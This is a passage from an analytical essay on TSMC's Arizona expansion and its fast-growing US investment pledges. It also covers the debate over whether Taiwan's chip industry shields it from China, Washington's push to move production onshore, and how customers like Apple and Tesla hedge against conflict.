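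The disagreement came up again in March 2025, when Wei stood with Trump at the White House and promised another $100 billion for Arizona. *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan* (Li, 2025), a DW report, quotes Wei as saying afterward that production lines outside Taiwan are "always driven by customer demand". Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, told DW that TSMC would not have raised its investment without pressure from Trump, who had talked of tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips. In its press release, TSMC credited Trump's "vision and support" in 2020 for the start of the project.

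Both explanations can be true. A tariff threat gives Apple or Nvidia a reason to ask for American-made chips, so political pressure reaches TSMC as orders. Customers also have ordinary commercial reasons to want a fab nearby, which an analyst quoted by AmCham Taiwan said makes it easier for them to run trials and speed up chip development. Wei has also used his rule to decide against building. In June 2025 he ruled out a fab in one region because TSMC had no customer there, according to Wu (2025).

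However, TSMC has good reason to emphasize its customers' role. Taiwan's opposition party, the Kuomintang, had attacked the government over the March deal and warned that it could hollow out the island's technology industry. That criticism would have been harder to answer if TSMC had admitted to yielding to Washington.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown more than twentyfold since 2020. Wei announced the latest increase, of $100 billion, on July 16, 2026 (Zafar, 2026, *TSMC Stacks its US Pledge to $265 Billion Amidst AI Chip Demand*).

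| Announced | Planned total | What TSMC planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab, making 5-nanometer chips from 2024 | Taipei Times |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab, making 3-nanometer chips from 2026 | TechCentral |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center | Li |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more plants | Zafar |

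At the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab on December 4, Wei joked that he had to add $100 billion every time he met Trump. Trump then told the audience that the total was now $365 billion, a figure Stimson (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. TSMC told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the total was still $265 billion, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Wei was referring to the July pledge. His joke fits poorly with "always driven by customer demand", although the leaders of AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm also attended the ceremony.

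Taiwan's economics ministry approved $44 billion of TSMC's US investment between December 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). This is about a sixth of the planned total. The rest depends on future decisions by the company and the ministry, which could change if demand for AI chips falls.

The plants in Japan and Germany have had less attention. In June 2025, Wei blamed worsening traffic for delays to TSMC's expansion in Japan (Wu, 2025, *TSMC flags delays in Japan after ‘warm’ talks with Trump*). Nikkei Asia reported in December 2022 that TSMC was in talks to build its first European plant in Dresden, to supply the region's carmakers. Construction in Germany had begun by March 2025. Both projects have an obvious local customer, so they fit Wei's account better than Arizona does.

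### What Arizona makes, and at what cost

The first Arizona fab started production in 2024 and makes 4-nanometer chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the fifth fab's groundbreaking that AMD has already shipped millions of server processors containing chips from the first. The second fab should begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC has given no production date for the fifth. It plans to make 2-nanometer chips in Arizona by 2030, according to 快科技's *魏哲家：每次见特朗普 台积电都要追加1000亿美元投资！* (2026), and later the next generation, A14.

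TSMC does not yet make leading-edge chips in Arizona. It began making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan in December 2022, nearly five years before it is due to start in Arizona. For 2-nanometer chips, the delay could be about four years. This schedule is consistent with Wei's promise in March 2025 that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan.

After the July announcement, Taiwan's government repeated that the largest capacity and the newest technology must remain in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition reported. Two weeks earlier, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin had said the US was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

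Much less is known about Arizona's costs. Chang first put them at 50% above Taiwan's and later at perhaps double, but he made both estimates before the plant had produced a chip. Customers have claimed its output through 2027, so they are evidently willing to pay what TSMC charges. But Chang claimed that American fabs could not compete with Taiwanese ones, and for now they hardly have to, because TSMC's leading-edge lines in Taiwan are full. Competing will be harder for Arizona when customers can again choose where TSMC makes their chips.

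## Whether chips protect Taiwan, and how customers prepare for conflict

People in Taiwan watch the Arizona expansion closely because of security as well as cost. Many believe in what commentators call the silicon shield, the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking or gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Some worry that each fab abroad makes Taiwan easier to abandon.

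### Craig Addison's shield

The journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield", according to the Taipei Times (2022), and the Taipei Times (2009) traces the idea to his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. But Addison (2000) had already set out the whole argument in a September newspaper column, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, which mentioned the book as forthcoming. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, an academic chapter by Roger Chifeng Liu (2026), dates the idea to 2021, two decades too late.

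Addison's column was more about computers than chips. Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the US and Japan, and companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on Acer, Quanta and TSMC. A war would wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He expected China's president, Jiang Zemin, a former electronics minister, to understand this and hold back. He also thought the US would very probably fight for Taiwan, as it had for Kuwait, where he believed it was motivated more by oil than by democracy.

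The argument that Taiwan's tech industry protects it from attack now rests mainly on leading-edge chips. This makes the argument stronger, because other countries can assemble computers but none can match TSMC's output of these chips. It also means that a government that dislikes depending on Taiwan knows exactly what it has to replace.

Addison made two independent claims, one about Beijing and one about Washington. US export controls reduce what China would lose in a war, while fabs in Arizona reduce what the US would lose. Both claims assume that the two countries need the chips, that a war would stop the supply, that leaders would care enough about the loss to change their decisions, and that no substitute will be available soon.

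### Who needs the chips

The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips. Roger Liu notes that US agencies estimate Taiwan supplies over 90% of US imports of advanced logic chips, the kind that do the computing. He adds that TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter.

China accounts for a much smaller share of TSMC's revenue than North America does, but that share understates how much China depends on TSMC's chips. An iPhone processor counts as a sale to Apple, an American customer, even if a factory in China installs it in the phone. If a war disrupted TSMC's supply, mainland factories would also run short of the chips that customers such as Apple buy.

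US export controls are the main objection to the idea that chips protect Taiwan. If Washington already stops China from buying the best AI chips, Beijing has less to lose from a war. But the controls are incomplete. The US Commerce Department cleared Nvidia's H200 AI chips for Chinese buyers, according to the newsletter *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026), which cites the New York Times. The chips are assembled in Taiwan and pass through the US, which collects a 25% tariff. China therefore still has a stake in Taiwanese production, though Washington can reduce it at any time.

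### Whether the fabs would keep running

At the end of July 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, was expected in Taipei, Mark Liu told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factories inoperable. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, because the factories depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the US for materials, chemicals and engineering software, the Taipei Times reported. Morris Chang told CBS that October that a war would destroy everything at TSMC, according to Lee's Korean report of the interview, *Founder of Taiwan's TSMC Says "TSMC Would Be Devastated in War"*.

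Liu's reasoning agrees with what Cheng and Li found about suppliers. An army that captured a fab intact would still need foreign suppliers, whose governments would be very unlikely to let them help.

The Taipei Times raised the objection in 2009 that China could avoid attacking Hsinchu, where most of Taiwan's foundries stood at the time. But TSMC also makes leading-edge chips in Tainan, in the south of the island, and if Liu is right, an invader could stop a fab without hitting it.

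A more serious problem is that losing TSMC would hurt North America more than China. TSMC sells far more to North America, so a Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative power might accept TSMC's shutdown, or even see it as an advantage. China's smaller share would then weaken deterrence even if everyone agreed that the fabs would stop.

In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed deterring China with a threat that would make the loss of TSMC's facilities certain. They said destroying the facilities would immobilize Chinese high-tech industries during the war and cause economic damage for years afterward, as quoted by Hetzner (2022) in *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*. McKinney (2024) explains in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that the proposal was inspired by the comparison with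 Kuwait's oil and by the Chinese science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*.

If Liu is right, the threat to destroy the fabs would add little at the start of a war, because they would stop anyway. It would matter more later, since China could hope to restart captured fabs once trade resumed. But Taiwan would have to promise to wreck its largest company, and China might doubt that a government near defeat would do it.

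### How much leaders would care

Lee reported that Chang, speaking on CBS, thought Xi Jinping would refrain from attacking Taiwan if Xi put the economy first. Skeptics of the shield rarely deny that a war would be ruinous, but they doubt that Xi would put the economy first.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 is the closest thing to a test of the shield. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan before the island's first direct presidential election, and the US sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read the carriers as a warning against disrupting Taiwan's exports, and in his later documentary he suggested that the economic cost had stopped Beijing from going further. But Lee Teng-hui, then Taiwan's president, told him that China had never intended to attack. William Perry, the US defense secretary during the crisis, said in the same film that the shield raises the stakes but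 is not an absolute deterrent. As the Taipei Times pointed out, Addison interviewed no Chinese officials, so the film could not show why Beijing stopped.

Mark Liu has also been careful. He told CNN that people would "think twice" about an attack that cut off China's most advanced components. A year later he told the New York Times that semiconductors would not be China's reason to invade, and then added, "China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors." The Taipei Times took this as a rejection of the silicon shield. The two remarks are compatible, though, since the prospect of losing chips can make a leader hesitate without determining whether he invades. As chairman, Liu also had customers to reassure. He told CNN he hoped Taiwan would not suffer discrimination because it is close to China, and that worry gave him a reason to deny that his company makes the island a target.

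Chips cannot be the original reason the US supports Taiwan, though they could be an additional one. In January 1950 President Truman said the US would not get involved, and he changed course only when the Korean War began that June, 37 years before TSMC opened. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth because the US has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945, but Truman's January statement does not fit that account.

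If Taiwan's chips give the US a reason to defend it, the AI boom should have strengthened US support, but there is little sign that it has. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he had $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan on hold, according to Shalev. Trump said that a war so far from home was the last thing the US needed. The delay may be a bargaining tactic and does not show what he would do in a war, but it fits Roger Liu's caution that economic dependence does not automatically produce a reliable military commitment. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that the chips could entangle the US.

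John Cheng, a retired businessman, proposed a more modest image in the Taipei Times, comparing TSMC to a warning light that shows every economy how much it would suffer without the company. He wrote that Taiwan's protection has to come from deterrence, alliances and the resolve of its people. This seems about right, because the chips give Beijing and Washington a reason to avoid a war, but nobody has shown that the reason is strong enough to prevent one.

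### Washington asks for half

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has argued that Taiwan's dominance makes the island harder to defend, because the US could not get the chips it would need to do so if Taiwan made nearly all of them. In September 2025 he told the American channel NewsNation that he wanted half of the chips the US needs to be made at home and half in Taiwan. Taiwan's government replied that it had never agreed to such a split and would not.

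Lutnick is right about supply, since a country that runs out of chips in the first months of a war will find it harder to keep fighting. But making chips at home would also make it easier for the United States to stay out of the war. He was asking Taiwan to give up some of its leverage so that the United States would be better able to protect it, without a binding promise to do so.

The negotiations have since moved in his favor. The US and Taiwan announced a trade and investment deal in January 2026, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's July pledge as a result of that deal. The plan now covers 12 American plants for making and packaging chips. In early September, Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion of investment the following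 week, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, tried to defend the old position in *Foreign Affairs* in November, calling the island an "indispensable" partner in America's competition with China over AI. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reported the State Department's reply, which called Taiwan a global leader in advanced manufacturing and other fields. The department also welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion for factories in the US, so it was praising the move of production out of Taiwan in response to an argument that America needs the island. Taiwan's place in Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, is similarly ambiguous, because Washington lists it as a "non-signatory participant" beside 25 signatories.

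By December 4 Lutnick was describing his target as a forecast. At the groundbreaking in Phoenix he said that when Trump took office, the US made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used, and that the share was heading to 40% and then 50%, according to China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). He did not define "cutting-edge", and his department is not always careful with numbers. 黃's *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (2026) reports that the department posted Trump's inflated total for TSMC's investment after the ceremony.

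The Arizona site is now a partial substitute for Taiwan. It makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, 黃 notes. But it will remain years behind Taiwan on the newest nodes. The US will probably depend on Taiwan for its best chips into the early 2030s, but rely on it less for slightly older ones before then.

Taiwan's suppliers also make it hard to replace. In January 2023 MA-tek, a Taiwanese company that analyzes chips for TSMC and others, told Nikkei Asia that the industry's clustering gave the island "economic, defensive" advantages. A rival can copy one fab more easily than the hundreds of firms within a few hours' drive of it. But MA-tek was looking for business in Japan at the time, and the defensive advantage will shrink if enough suppliers follow TSMC abroad.

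### What customers asked TSMC to do

Companies that buy chips from Taiwan have money at stake, so their preparations are useful evidence of whether they see a substitute. Some began preparing early. In an interview before he retired in 2024, Mark Liu recalled that an international client had urged TSMC in December 2018 to have a "presence" in the US. Shortly before that, according to TVBS News' *How TSMC went global?*, Thomas Wright, a Brookings scholar who studied the US-China confrontation, had visited Liu in Taipei to ask about TSMC's technology and pass on American concerns. Liu called Wright's visit "a critical awakening".

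TSMC did not announce a plant until May 2020. Stan Shih, Acer's founder and then a TSMC director, said the decision might not be economically reasonable but met the market's needs. Liu did not name the client, and his story supports TSMC's argument that customers drive its expansion. But he also spoke openly about the pressure he had felt from American officials in 2019, which makes his account more believable.

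He had no illusions about why customers stayed. "If you're not leading, why would others need Taiwan?" he said.

Other companies reacted to the tension by moving some of their production. Fortune reported in 2023 that United Microelectronics Corp., Taiwan's second-largest foundry, described building facilities in Singapore and Japan as one of its "countermeasures". The British bicycle maker Brompton was pulling its supply chain out of Taiwan and mainland China. Warren Buffett bought $4.1 billion of TSMC shares in late 2022 and sold them all by the following spring, telling Nikkei that geopolitical tension had been a consideration. A phone maker that needs TSMC's processors cannot leave as quickly as an investor, so its continued orders are weak evidence of whether it expects a war.

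### Pelosi's visit and the labels

Pelosi landed in Taipei on August 2, 2022, and China responded with military exercises around the island. Soon afterward, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese customs officials were holding shipments to a factory in Suzhou owned by Pegatron, a Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. The officials were checking whether the forms or cartons said "Taiwan" or "Republic of China", the island's official name. A Pegatron executive had just attended a lunch with Pelosi.

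Nikkei Asia reported that Apple then asked its suppliers to follow a long-standing Chinese rule and label parts from Taiwan as made in "Taiwan, China" or "Chinese Taipei". Apple feared that customs delays would interrupt preparations for the new iPhone that autumn. Taiwan had its own rule requiring exporters to write "Taiwan" or "Republic of China", so complying with one government's rule could mean breaking the other's.

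Pegatron said its factory was running normally, and the trouble was tiny compared with a blockade. But it showed how China can pressure Taiwanese suppliers without using military force or stopping a fab. The silicon shield offers little protection against such pressure, because Beijing can delay selected shipments while letting through the chips its own factories need.

Companies can prepare for this kind of trouble with extra stock, a second assembly site or correct labels, but one executive told Nikkei Asia in the May 2023 "indispensable economy" story that contingency plans would be useless in a war. That is close to the truth for a company whose main processor comes only from Taiwan, but too pessimistic for one that can get most of its parts elsewhere, as carmakers have tried to do.

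### Tesla's "OOC" and "OOT"

In May 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that Tesla wanted suppliers to start making parts outside both China and Taiwan as early as 2025. Six supply chain executives described the request, according to Taiwan News. The request covered printed circuit boards, displays and electronic control units for cars sold outside China. One Taiwanese supplier said Tesla wanted all its components to be "OOC" and "OOT" (out of China and out of Taiwan), starting with new projects in 2025.

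Tesla wanted to avoid disruption if tension in the region rose before the US presidential election. It made the request before Washington raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Asks Suppliers to Avoid China, Taiwan as Early as 2025*, so the increase cannot have prompted it. General Motors and Ford had asked suppliers to explore similar moves but had made no formal requests.

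Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on Nikkei Asia, so they don't independently confirm it. Six sources are a good number for a report of this kind, but some of them may have been describing the same conversation with Tesla, and a supplier might exaggerate a customer's demand to explain a new factory to its shareholders. One supplier said it had already responded by expanding in Thailand, which is stronger evidence than a request.

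Circuit board production can move to Thailand because many companies in several countries make boards and the designs are easy to transfer. A carmaker has to test the new supplier's boards, but it does not have to redesign the car. Even so, an executive told Nikkei Asia, as quoted by InsideEVs, that avoiding both places was "really hard and costly" because the mature supply chain is there.

Production of a leading-edge chip is much harder to move. Engineers design the chip around the rules of one foundry's process, so switching to Samsung means redesigning and retesting much of it, and Samsung may get fewer working chips from each wafer. Only a few companies can make such chips. TrendForce notes that, at the time of the report, TSMC made Tesla's D1, a processor for training AI, on its 7-nanometer node with advanced packaging. A car with a Thai circuit board can therefore still depend on a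 chip from Taiwan. Tesla later turned to Samsung as well, but reportedly because TSMC's leading-edge fabs were full.

A later report about Tesla did not include Taiwan. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla had told suppliers to keep parts made in China out of cars built in the US, according to *Tesla requires US supply chains to strip out China-made components* (Saha, 2025). A Tesla vice president denied that the company excludes suppliers by country of origin and said that more than 60 of its Chinese suppliers belonged to its global network, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla Doesn’t Exclude Suppliers Based on Country of Origin, VP Says*. Both accounts could be true, because Tesla could keep its Chinese suppliers and ask them to build the parts in Mexico. Tesla may have decided that leaving Taiwan was too expensive, or the newer report may have been about a different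 request.
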